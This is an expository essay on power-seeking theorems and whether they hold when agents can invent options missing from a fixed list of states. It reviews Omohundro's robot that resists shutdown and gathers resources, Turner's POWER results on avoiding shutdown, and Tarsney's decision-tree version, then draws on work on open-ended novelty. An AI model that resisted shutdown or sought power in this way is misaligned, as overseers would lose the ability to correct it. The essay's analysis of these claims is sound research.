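# Do power-seeking theorems hold when agents can create new options?

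## What do power-seeking theorems claim, and what do they take as given?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what goal-directed agents tend to do when their goals are unknown. They make precise instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will often find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. The theorems assume that the situations an agent can be in are listed in advance. But real agents invent tools, build artefacts and create situations that nobody listed. Whether the theorems hold for such agents depends on exactly what was proved and which steps of the proofs rely on the list.

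### The informal claim

The idea is older than the theorems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) explained it with a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from March 2008. A robot that values only games of chess has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because once off it plays no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro thought the argument applied whatever the goal was, and whether the builders had used neural networks or theorem provers. He also expected such systems to improve their own software and hardware, since a gain in efficiency would benefit them over the whole of the future. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the lecture, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly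 counteract them.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis more carefully. He argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

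Bostrom wrote that an agent with better engineering can create a wider range of structures, faster and with less material and energy. Better technology therefore expands the set of things the agent could bring about. In his account, the value of resources also depends on technology, because matter and energy are only as valuable as what an agent can use them for. But he noted that new technology takes effort to develop and learn, and that an agent might leave a technology alone because it foresees no use for it or fears that it would threaten the agent's stability. He also warned that convergent goals do not make behaviour easy to predict in detail, since a very intelligent agent might exploit physical phenomena that nobody has discovered yet.

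The theorems described below make parts of this informal claim precise. They capture survival and keeping options open well, but they don't capture invention, because agents in these models can't add anything to the set of things that can happen.

### A world as a list of states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, replaced the informal argument with proofs. Its setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has a finite set of states, each a complete situation of the agent's world, and a finite set of actions. For every state and action, it gives the probability that the agent moves to each state next. A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave, and modellers often use it to represent death or shutdown.

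A reward function assigns each state a number for how good that state is according to the agent's goal. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields more discounted reward on average. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies.

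### Counting goals in Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates most of its argument with a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. This version has only three outcomes. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The game's usual score doesn't matter. The agent may have any utility function, which here means any three numbers for the three outcomes, and it chooses the outcome with the highest number.

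Suppose an agent, called u in the table, gives death a utility of 10, one fruit 5 and the other 0, so it runs into the ghost. Now rearrange the three numbers in every possible way.

| Utility function | Death | Fruit 1 | Fruit 2 | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | Left, and die |
| u, with death and fruit 1 swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right, and live |
| u, with death and fruit 2 swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Right, and live |
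| u′ (u, with the two fruits swapped) | 10 | 0 | 5 | Left, and die |
| u′, with death and fruit 1 swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Right, and live |
| u′, with death and fruit 2 swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Right, and live |

Two of the six utility functions send Pac-Man to the ghost and four keep him alive. This 2 to 1 ratio doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its number with that of either fruit produces a utility function that favours staying alive, so each function that favours dying corresponds to two different ones that favour living.

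The six rows form an orbit, which is the set of all reward functions that one can make from a single reward function by swapping which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues use orbits to say what "most" means. Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the value of going right and the value of going left. Then f ≥ g holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit,

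number of members with f > g  ≥  number of members with f < g.

This is weaker than the everyday word in one respect, since an equal count on both sides is enough. It is quite strong in another, because the inequality has to hold inside each orbit separately, so there is no family of goals, closed under such swaps, in which the tendency reverses. Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters, and note that giving each member one vote is a choice, because designers may be much more likely to specify some members than others. For example, someone training a Pac-Man agent will hardly ever reward it for dying. The theorems therefore describe how goals divide up when all rearrangements are treated alike, and forecasting what a particular system will do also requires knowing something about where its goals come from.

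### POWER and the copying theorem

Going right in Pac-Man keeps more outcomes within reach. To connect this with power, Turner and colleagues needed a measure of how much an agent can do from a given state. They began with a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V(s, γ, R) is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can expect from state s onwards, so the average of this value over many reward functions would seem to be a natural measure. It has two faults. It includes the reward for s itself, where the agent already is and about which it can do nothing, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER corrects both:

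POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R drawn at random from a distribution D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, and the factor in front rescales the total to something like a reward per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has POWER 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward it finds there, which averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state for good or move to a neighbouring state and stay there for good, the first state's POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. If the agent can visit the neighbour but has to come back after every visit, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only on every other step. This is about 0.58 for an agent that cares a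 great deal about the future, with γ near 1. Power-seeking in this sense is always a comparison between two actions, where one seeks more POWER than the other if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

No ranking of states by POWER can hold for every distribution D. For example, if D puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only the terminal state, then that state has the highest POWER. This is why the theorems are stated over orbits of distributions.

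For each policy, Turner and colleagues record how much discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each state. The record is a vector with one entry per state. Write F(s) for the set of all such records that some policy can produce from state s. F(s) is then the mathematical form of the agent's options at s, the things it could bring about from there. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if one can exchange states in pairs so that every option at s′ turns into an option at s. The central result is this:

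If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most reward functions, at every γ from 0 to 1.

A state whose options include a relabelled copy of the options at another state, s′, has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions. Strictly speaking, "most" refers to distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is the special case of a distribution with all its weight on that function. The copy only needs to include the options at s′ that are strictly best for some reward function, because an optimal agent gains nothing from having the others.

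The proof uses the same argument as the Pac-Man example. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of states on the left and a pair on the right. From the left state, the agent can stay put or alternate between the two left states. From the right state, it can do the corresponding things on the right, and it can also move to the neighbour and remain there. If the left pair is exchanged with the right pair, the left options become two of the three right options. Exchanging the rewards in the same way turns any distribution under which the left state has more POWER into one under which the right state has more. Different distributions remain different after the exchange, so at least as many distributions give the right state more POWER as give the left state more. The reverse claim fails because the right state has an additional option that is best for some goals.

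Similar reasoning applies to actions. If the options available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, and the environment's layout meets some conditions, then the first action is both optimal and POWER-seeking for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues apply this to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can still bring about, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

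The best-known conclusion is that most reward functions make avoiding shutdown at least as good as accepting it. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the lasting outcome counts. If such an agent has at least two states in which it could remain forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else. Shutdown, when modelled as one terminal state, is just one of the possible lasting outcomes. In the full game of Pac-Man, an agent that dies immediately gives up thousands of others.

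What the theorem covers is where such agents end up. How they get there is a separate matter, and Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They also find that the copying condition is hard to meet when the environment contains irregular randomness. And the part of Omohundro's claim that deals with resources remains a conjecture in their paper: they expect far-sighted optimal policies to accumulate resources, but do not prove it. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier built a separate model with resources in it.)

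### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli show that the result does not depend on perfect optimisation, which matters because optimal policies are rare outside small problems. The counting argument needs the decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal setting changes which outcome it brings about.

Let θ be the setting, for example a utility function, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A. Let B be another set of outcomes. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit of settings, there are n permutations with the following properties. Each of them turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B, each yields a setting that the procedure can accept, and no two of them ever yield the same setting. Then, in every orbit,

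number of settings with f(B | θ) > f(A | θ)  ≥  n × number of settings with f(B | θ) < f(A | θ).

The proof uses n permutations, each of which maps the set of A-favouring settings to an equally large set of B-favouring ones. These n sets do not overlap, so together they are n times as large as the A-favouring set. In Pac-Man, where A is death and B is the two fruits, n is 2.

The theorem does not require the agent to maximise anything. A procedure could read a number from 1 to 6 and send Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping the 1 for any other number saves him, so five of the six settings favour survival. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also qualifies, trivially, because Pac-Man survives two times out of three whatever the setting. A procedure that chooses death under every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. Turner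 and Tadepalli speculate that more useful and capable learning methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

Their second game shows that the result depends on what is counted. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, "down" is one option against four, so the factor n is 4 in favour of doing something else. But if the agent will die unless it climbs down, and it cares about where it ends up, most reward functions favour "down" because it leads to a larger set of later situations. Both counts are correct, but they favour opposite choices because one is of actions and the other is of consequences. To examine whether agents tend to leave the first room of the game, Turner and Tadepalli count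 the observations an agent could have after 1,000 steps.

### Tarsney's version with decision trees

Several philosophers, including Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, have doubted that these results show much outside their own setting. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) shares part of this worry. The earlier theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards over time or that its environment has a special structure, and Tarsney wanted a version with fewer such assumptions.

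Tarsney's agent moves through a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is determined by chance. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and L(t) is the set of lotteries the agent can choose from at the start of tree t. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random in a way meant to capture ignorance: any assignment of utilities is as likely as any rearrangement of it, no region of possible assignments has probability zero, and the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

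His simplest notion of power is inclusion. Tree t₁ gives more power than tree t₂ if L(t₁) contains every lottery in L(t₂) and some others. A random agent is then more likely to choose t₁, because it can get anything there that it could get in t₂, and for some goals the additional lotteries are strictly better. If L(t₁) extends beyond L(t₂) in every direction, a relation he calls interiority, the agent will choose t₁ with probability 1, and may accept some loss or risk to get there.

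Survival fits this pattern under a mild idealisation. A dead agent has one lottery left, and a living agent could probably get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. As Tarsney concedes, though, inclusion is very demanding, since nearly every real choice closes off something the alternative would have left open.

Permuted inclusion is a weaker condition. Under it, tree t₁ has at least as much power as t₂ if, after some rearrangement of the outcomes, every lottery in L(t₂) is in L(t₁). This is close to the copying condition of Turner and colleagues, and its conclusion is similarly weak. A random agent is at least as likely to choose t₁ as t₂, but not necessarily more likely, even when t₁ offers lotteries beyond the copy of L(t₂).

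Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. Going up yields them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down allows a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power by this definition. But the agent will go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up. The extra lottery only moves more probability from the first outcome to the second, which the other lottery from going down already does relative to going up. The random agent is strictly more likely to choose t₁ if the rearranged lotteries of t₂ lie in the interior of L(t₁).

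Tarsney proves that no scale of power that ranks every pair of situations can also predict what random agents will tend to choose. For example, suppose two decision trees have the same ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can strike out any one outcome and get an even lottery over the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome will choose the first tree, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, against 11/12 in the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome will choose the second tree, where its expected utility is 3/12, against 1/9 in the first. Which tree a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is, and ignorance about goals does not settle that.

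Tarsney's results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for almost any goal. He thinks the theorems may be relatively uninformative about agents with many powerful rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things.

### Where the fixed list does its work

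In all of these proofs, the list of states or outcomes is complete before the agent acts, and specific steps rely on this completeness.

Both models define goals over the listed states or outcomes. For Turner and colleagues, a reward function is a vector with one entry per state, and for Tarsney, a utility function assigns a number to each member of the outcome set. If a device is left off the list, no goal in the model can assign it a high or low value.

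The permutations act on the same list. An orbit contains the rearrangements of a fixed number of rewards over a fixed number of states, and the symmetric group in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem consists of all permutations of d items. The number d is fixed and finite even when the set of possible settings is infinite, as it is for utility functions in Pac-Man. The factor of 2 in that example comes directly from the list, which has two fruits and one death. Turner and Tadepalli give the rule of thumb that a proportionally larger set of outcomes produces a proportionally stronger tendency.

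Comparisons between option sets also depend on the list of states. The records in F(s) and F(s′) all have one entry per state, and one set contains a copy of the other only if swapping some of those states produces it. The list also determines the maximum possible POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the expected highest reward in the state set. With independent uniform rewards, this limit is 3/4 for three states and 10/11 for ten. An agent that can move to any listed state in one step and stay there already reaches this limit. Absolute power in Tarsney's sense is also relative to a given set, since it means control over every outcome in that set.

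Plain inclusion depends less on the finite list of outcomes than the other conditions do. It requires only that whatever is available in one situation is also available in the other, with no exchange of outcomes. Tarsney still uses the list to show that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries, because he defines the agent's random utility function over those outcomes.

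Turner and colleagues say their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise and suspect that more complex environments produce stronger incentives to seek power. They hope to extend the results to partially observable environments, suboptimal policies, and sets of outcomes that are only nearly copies of each other, but not to a state set that grows. A finite MDP can include a state in which the agent owns a machine that does not exist today, but the modeller has to specify that state in advance. When the agent builds the machine, it moves from one listed state to another.

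## What counts as a new option, and could it have been listed in advance?

How much a fixed list of states leaves out depends on what "new option" means. People use the phrase for several different events, and such a list can include some of them.

### Four events that look alike

An agent may reach a listed state for the first time, as when a chess player reaches a legal position that is new to her. It may notice an action that was always available, such as a keyboard shortcut that has been in a program for years. It may build something that changes what its actions do, such as a ladder that lets it climb to places it couldn't reach before. Or it may produce a kind of thing that the existing description has no word for. These events can be called reaching, noticing, building and producing a new kind.

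Counts of novelty often mix creating a new option with reaching one that already existed. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), a study of how one new thing leads to another, used records of music listening and of tags that people attach to items online. A listener produces a novelty by playing a song for the first time, which is reaching, since the song was already in the catalogue. In the tagging data, a novelty is either a newly created tag or a user's first use of a tag that someone else introduced.

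A single event can also count as more than one of the four, depending on who describes it. In the game Minecraft, players dig up blocks and turn them into other things. Breaking a stone block by hand yields nothing, but breaking it with a wooden pickaxe yields stone to build with. A player who makes a pickaxe has built something that changes what her actions do. To the programmers who wrote the recipe, she has reached a state that the code already allowed. And if she was carrying the wood before she learned the recipe, she has noticed an action that was already available to her.

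The same goes for a newly synthesised molecule. Chemists who describe molecules by their atoms and bonds can write down a formula long before anyone makes the substance, so making it means reaching an option that was already listed. If they describe substances by what people use them for, the list changes over time, and a list of materials from 1800 would have no entry for plastics.

A company exists as a legal form only where people recognise it. It can own property, sign contracts and outlive all its members. Before company law existed, merchants had people, buildings and paper, but nobody could buy a share in a company.

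A new proof technique is harder to classify. In 1891, Georg Cantor published his diagonal argument, which showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Written in a formal language with fixed axioms, his proof is a finite string of symbols that was valid before he thought of it, so in that sense he noticed something that already existed. But the technique is a pattern that many proofs share, and no list of the proof methods known in 1890 would have included it. Mathematicians later applied it to questions that nobody was asking in 1891, such as what computers cannot compute.

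### Novelty relative to a model

In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) base a classification on this dependence on description. They study open-ended systems, which keep producing novelty, and argue that one cannot say what is new in a system without a model of it. The concepts people use to write such models form a meta-model, which limits what any of the models can describe. For example, a model that describes a cell's chemistry with ordinary differential equations for concentrations cannot show where in the cell a molecule is.

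One account distinguishes three grades of novelty. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) gives the grades different names, based on how each grade relates to the space of possible behaviours.

| Grade | What changes | Examples | Taylor's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | A value within the model | A finch's beak grows; the price of an existing good rises | Exploratory |
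| Innovation | The model, which gains a new type or dimension | A new species; a new product | Expansive |
| Emergence | The meta-model, which gains a new concept | Single cells form a multicellular organism; people pool their resources and form a company | Transformational |

Banzhaf and colleagues call only innovation and emergence open-ended. A running car is not open-ended in this sense, because nothing that happens as it runs changes the number or kind of its parts. The first company ever formed is a case of emergence, because a framework of individual people and crowds has no concept of a group that acts in its own right. The next company is only an innovation, because the concept already exists.

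Reaching counts as variation in this scheme. Building a tool is variation if the model already has a variable for it, and innovation if someone has to add one. A new kind requires at least innovation, and emergence if existing concepts cannot describe it. Noticing has no grade of its own because it changes the agent's own model and doesn't require any change in the world.

The grade of an event depends partly on how the modeller chooses to describe it. When a species dies out, the extinction counts as an innovation if she deletes the species from the model, but as variation if she keeps it and sets its population to zero. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that a modeller whose description already fits the world after a new species has appeared will not see its appearance as a step outside the model.

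In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues instead define novelty as unpredictability under an observer's model, given what the observer has seen so far. As *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes, the same thing can then be novel to one observer and not to another. An outcome can also be novel even if it was listed in advance, just as a gambler who knows all 52 cards in the pack still cannot predict the next one. For power-seeking theorems, whether an option was missing from the list matters more than whether it was predictable, because the theorems already allow for chance among listed states.

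### The argument that nobody can state the possibilities beforehand

If every novelty is relative to a model, could a good enough model have contained everything from the start? Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue from five premises in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that no such model exists for the evolution of life.

1. A law of motion needs a space of possibilities that is fixed beforehand. Physicists call it the phase space. For balls on a billiard table, it consists of all the positions and momenta that the balls can have within the table's edges.
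2. For evolution, the space has to contain the features on which natural selection acts. These are organs, functions and an organism's dealings with its surroundings. The function of a part is whatever it does that helps to keep the whole organism going, so the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make heart sounds.
3. The possible uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no procedure can list them.
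4. Evolution keeps finding such uses, and each one adds something to the space.
5. Nobody can state an organism's niche independently of the organism. Which features of the surroundings matter to it becomes clear only once it has survived there.

They conclude that no one can state in advance how the space of possibilities in evolution will change. Biologists therefore lack both the equations of motion and the boundary conditions needed to solve them, and no law entails the course of evolution.

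Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that lets a fish hover at a given depth. They say it derives from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some of these lungs, and the ratio of air to water in the resulting sac could then control buoyancy. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium might evolve to live only inside them. Natural selection favoured the swim bladder because it helped the fish, not because it could house worms. Longo and colleagues therefore say that the swim bladder "enables" the worm's evolution without causing it. They add that the jaw bones of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear, and that some bacterial flagella consist of proteins that once had unrelated functions. They ask whether anyone could name all the new uses that evolution might find for human body parts in the next three million years.

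Kauffman's term for what lies within reach at a given time is the adjacent possible. Others define it in two rather different ways. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes it as all potential configurations one step away from the system's current state. In that sense every MDP has an adjacent possible, namely the states that the agent can reach with one action, and anyone with the transition probabilities can read it off. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, describes it as an indefinite number of things that can become actual given how the world is now. This is closer to Kauffman's own use. On his view people are ignorant of what can happen as well as of what will. (Some researchers have written equations for how fast the adjacent possible grows, which need only a count of its members.)

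Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, extends the argument to objects and the economy. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for a share of the catch. In another example, which Kauffman says may be only a story, engineers trying to build a tractor mount a huge engine on one chassis after another, and each chassis breaks. Then one of them realises that the engine block is rigid enough to serve as the chassis. Kauffman also cites a newspaper report about a man in Tokyo who scanned his 2,000 books into his iPad and sold them to make room for a baby. The man then did the same for other people in small flats, for a percentage of the sales, which was a business Apple presumably did not have in mind.

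These examples make it plausible that people fail to foresee new uses, but they do not establish the third premise, which is the weakest step in the argument. A procedure may be able to list a collection even if the collection is indefinite and has no natural order. English sentences have no natural order either, but a program can print every string of letters, shortest first and then alphabetically. Any use that someone will ever describe in English is described somewhere in the output. Longo and colleagues need the further claim that no fixed language is enough, and they make it when they say that describing new functions may take new names and new meanings. The string "scan other people's books into their iPads" was on the list in 1900, but it did not describe a business then, because "iPad" had no meaning. Whether machines can find new uses is a separate question for experiments to answer.

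The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa raises the same difficulty about models of the brain. A network model starts with a fixed set of nodes, such as brain regions. In *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024), Pessoa observes that this assumes we can list in advance everything that matters. He thinks this may be feasible in some cases, but not for biological systems in general.

### Why they assign no probabilities

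Longo and colleagues argue that new functions cannot be assigned probabilities in advance, although unpredictable outcomes often can. A thrown die, for example, must land on one of six faces, and each has a probability of 1/6 because the die is symmetrical. In statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, microstates with the same energy likewise have the same probability. In both cases, the probabilities come from a symmetry between possibilities that are already given. Without a list of possibilities, we cannot define such a symmetry or divide the probability among them.

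The power-seeking theorems depend on the same two ingredients, since they treat all rearrangements of a goal over the listed states or outcomes alike.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because one can estimate the probability that something unlisted will turn up without listing what it might be. The statistician I. J. Good published a standard way to do this for samples of animals in 1953, and credited it to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies and 30 of them are the only examples of their species so far, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 30 in 1,000. The estimate assumes that conditions stay much the same, which is doubtful for inventions. Even when it works, it doesn't describe the new species. An agent can use it to judge how often unlisted options will appear, but to compute an expected reward it would also need to know how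 much reward they would bring.

### A list that physics already supplies

Many physicists would reply that the complete list exists. Each of N particles in a box has three coordinates of position and three of momentum, so 6N numbers describe the whole system, and each combination of values is a microstate. On this view, swim bladders and tractors are arrangements of particles, so the space of microstates included them before any existed. When the first swim bladder appeared, the system entered a part of that space it had never occupied before. *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (Kauffman, 2022) describes this view in order to reject it as an account of life.

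A varying number of particles doesn't weaken the reply. As Longo and colleagues acknowledge, physicists know what properties an additional particle would have and how likely it is to appear, so the dimensions it adds to the space are of familiar types.

One can make similar lists for anything with a finite design. Living things build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins that are 200 units long, a figure Kauffman himself gives. Montévil (2018), in *Possibility spaces and the notion of novelty*, discusses the set of all music scores and the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all books of a given length. Proofs are finite strings too, and a program that runs forever can print every valid proof in a given formal system. On this view, new options are new only to us, because the world moves within a space of possibilities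 that was always there.

Kauffman has two defences. The first is that the universe will never produce more than a tiny fraction of the possible proteins, so history determines which complex things exist. That is true, but a state that never occurs can still be listed in advance. Longo and colleagues concede this in discussing glass, which also takes on only some of its possible arrangements, all within a stable phase space.

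The other defence is that functions are real features of the world. Van der Merwe stresses that Kauffman locates the division between physics and life in the world, not in how people model it. But according to van der Merwe, Kauffman assumes without argument that biology's central terms refer to things that exist independently of us. The 2012 paper makes this position harder to hold, because in it Longo and colleagues call the phase spaces of physics a human invention for making phenomena intelligible. If the fixed spaces are inventions, it is natural to think the changing ones are too. Longo and colleagues also accept that physics could in principle explain a heart that already exists.

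So the reply refutes the claim that new things fall outside every possible list, but it is less useful to a person or machine that has to choose what to do.

### What the reply costs

Montévil argues that defining a set is different from defining each of its members. Mathematicians can define the set of real numbers, but most real numbers have no definition of their own because there are more real numbers than finite definitions. Each music score is finite and could be written out individually, but a rule that generates all scores does not identify the symphonies that a music lover would enjoy. A general definition is often enough in physics, where the same analysis of free fall applies to a body of any mass, but it is often not enough in biology. For example, the set of all DNA sequences is enough for studying how DNA is copied, but not for determining what kind of organism a given sequence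 produces.

Let Ω be the set of fine states, such as microstates. A coarse description divides Ω into cells, each containing the fine states that share a description. A goal stated in coarse terms must give every fine state in a cell the same reward, so it can single out a class of states only if the class is made up of whole cells. With eight fine states and three cells, only 2³ = 8 of the 2⁸ = 256 classes meet this condition. The fine list includes all the members of the other 248, but someone who thinks in the coarse terms can't refer to those classes, and so can't want them or plan for them. A new kind is a class that isn't made up of whole cells. Before the engineer's idea, a tractor with its engine as chassis would have been in the same cell as other assemblies of engine, wheels and steel.

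The fine description can express all 256 classes, but it doesn't show which are worth having. For the proteins, someone would first have to think of asking which of the 10²⁶⁰ sequences can, for example, carry a tension load, and then work out the answer.

Real agents must use coarse descriptions. Kauffman cites a result by Devereaux and colleagues that no modeller inside the universe can have a complete model of it, and real agents run out of memory and time long before they reach that limit. In a related concession, Banzhaf and colleagues grant that a system with finitely many states cannot strictly be open-ended, but they call it "effectively open-ended" as long as further open-ended events are possible. Physical systems such as the biosphere are effectively open-ended with respect to innovation, because they could explore only an insignificant fraction of the interesting states within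 the age of the universe.

Leonard Savage faced the same problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which gave expected-utility theory its best-known foundation. His theory requires a person to list every state of the world and every consequence before choosing. Savage thought this far beyond anyone's power for a whole life, and even for a picnic or a game of chess. He proposed that people apply the theory to small worlds. A small world ignores some of the distinctions in a larger one, so each of its states is a set of states in the larger world. A final consequence in the small world usually leads to further choices in the larger one. For example, a person choosing a car may treat owning a convertible as an outcome with a fixed value, though its value depends on the weather and on where she later decides to drive. Savage admitted he had no general rule for choosing a good small world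 and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

Savage's large world, which he called the grand world, is still a complete list, so the distinction between small and large worlds doesn't by itself support Kauffman. But it does show that new options appear in small worlds, when a consequence someone had treated as final turns out to contain choices she had not distinguished.

The power-seeking theorems also concern small worlds. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, but no microstate is terminal, because the particles of a switched-off machine keep moving. Their theorems also require a finite set of states, whereas positions and momenta in classical physics vary continuously. To apply the theorems, a modeller has to group the microstates into finitely many cells, and this grouping leaves things out. Physics therefore doesn't supply a complete list to which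 the theorems apply.

In human affairs, the descriptions themselves have effects. Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of a storm that meets the legal definition of a hurricane and so releases reconstruction money, which people use to build dykes and drainage canals. An equally physical storm that missed the definition would not have led to them. A defender of the fixed list can correctly answer that laws and definitions are patterns of ink and brain activity, which are also somewhere in Ω, but nobody could predict the dykes without using the word "hurricane" or something equivalent.

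### What a sufficiently large MDP can absorb

An MDP absorbs reaching completely, since a first visit to a listed state is an ordinary transition.

A fixed model can also represent building, but it needs more states. Suppose a model of Minecraft records only where the player stands. Striking the same rock then sometimes yields stone and sometimes doesn't, and the model seems to need new transition probabilities whenever she makes a tool. If the modeller adds to each state whether the player has a pickaxe, the probabilities are fixed again. With n places and m tools, there are n × 2^m states, so 20 tools multiply the number of states by about a million. This works as long as the modeller knows which tools are possible and what each of them does. A game's programmers know both, but chemists working on new molecules can list the structures and often find out what one does only by making it.

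When an agent notices an action it had overlooked, whether that action could have been listed in advance depends on whose MDP is meant. The modeller's MDP contains the action from the start. An optimal policy by definition takes every available action into account, so an optimal agent never overlooks one. To represent an agent that overlooks actions, the modeller can record in each state which actions the agent knows about. Researchers have studied MDPs with this kind of unawareness. The agent's own model is still incomplete, and the agent cannot add the missing action until it has found it.

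A large MDP may include all the microstates that will one day count as companies, or as applications of a proof technique, but nothing in it groups them into these new kinds. So no goal that anyone holds beforehand can refer to those kinds. With hindsight, the modeller can always add the missing kind. For example, she can write today's company law into a model of the Middle Ages, which makes founding a company an ordinary transition. That doesn't help with forecasting, which has to use the descriptions available at the time.

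The modeller can also add a state called "something unforeseen". This lets the probabilities sum to one, and she can even estimate how often the agent will end up there. But she cannot say what the agent could do next, and the theorems' comparisons depend on that information because they rank states by the options that follow them.

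## What happens to the counting argument when the state set grows or is redrawn?

After an agent invents new options, a modeller can add them to her list of outcomes and count goals over the longer list. Whether more goals favour inventing depends on how finely she describes what the agent gains and what it gives up.

### An illustration

In this made-up example, an agent can bring about any one of k outcomes. If it builds a workshop, it loses c of these outcomes and gains m new ones. It chooses the outcome with the highest utility. The utilities are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

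There are k + m outcomes in all, and each is equally likely to be the best. If the best one is new, building is strictly better than not building. If it is one that the workshop forecloses, building is strictly worse. Otherwise the agent can get it either way. So:

P(building is better) = m / (k + m)

P(building is worse) = c / (k + m)

P(no difference) = (k − c) / (k + m)

With k = 10, c = 2 and m = 6, building is better for 6/16 of goals and worse for 2/16, a ratio of three to one in its favour. Tarsney mentions independent draws as one way to get such probabilities and leaves the calculations to later work. The same fractions hold without independence inside any orbit whose members give the 16 outcomes 16 different utilities.

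Suppose that one of the two foreclosed outcomes is a garden on the site. The modeller listed it as one outcome, but she could have listed a rose garden, a vegetable garden, an orchard and a lawn. If she splits each foreclosed outcome into four variants, then k = 16 and c = 8. Building is now better for 6/22 of goals and worse for 8/22. This reverses the earlier result, although the site, the workshop and the agent's abilities have not changed.

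| How the modeller lists the outcomes | Better to build | Worse to build | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outcomes only | 0 | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Old and new outcomes | 6/16 | 2/16 | 8/16 |
| Each foreclosed outcome as four variants | 6/22 | 8/22 | 8/22 |
| Every outcome as four variants | 24/64 | 8/64 | 32/64 |
| All new outcomes as a single one | 1/11 | 2/11 | 8/11 |

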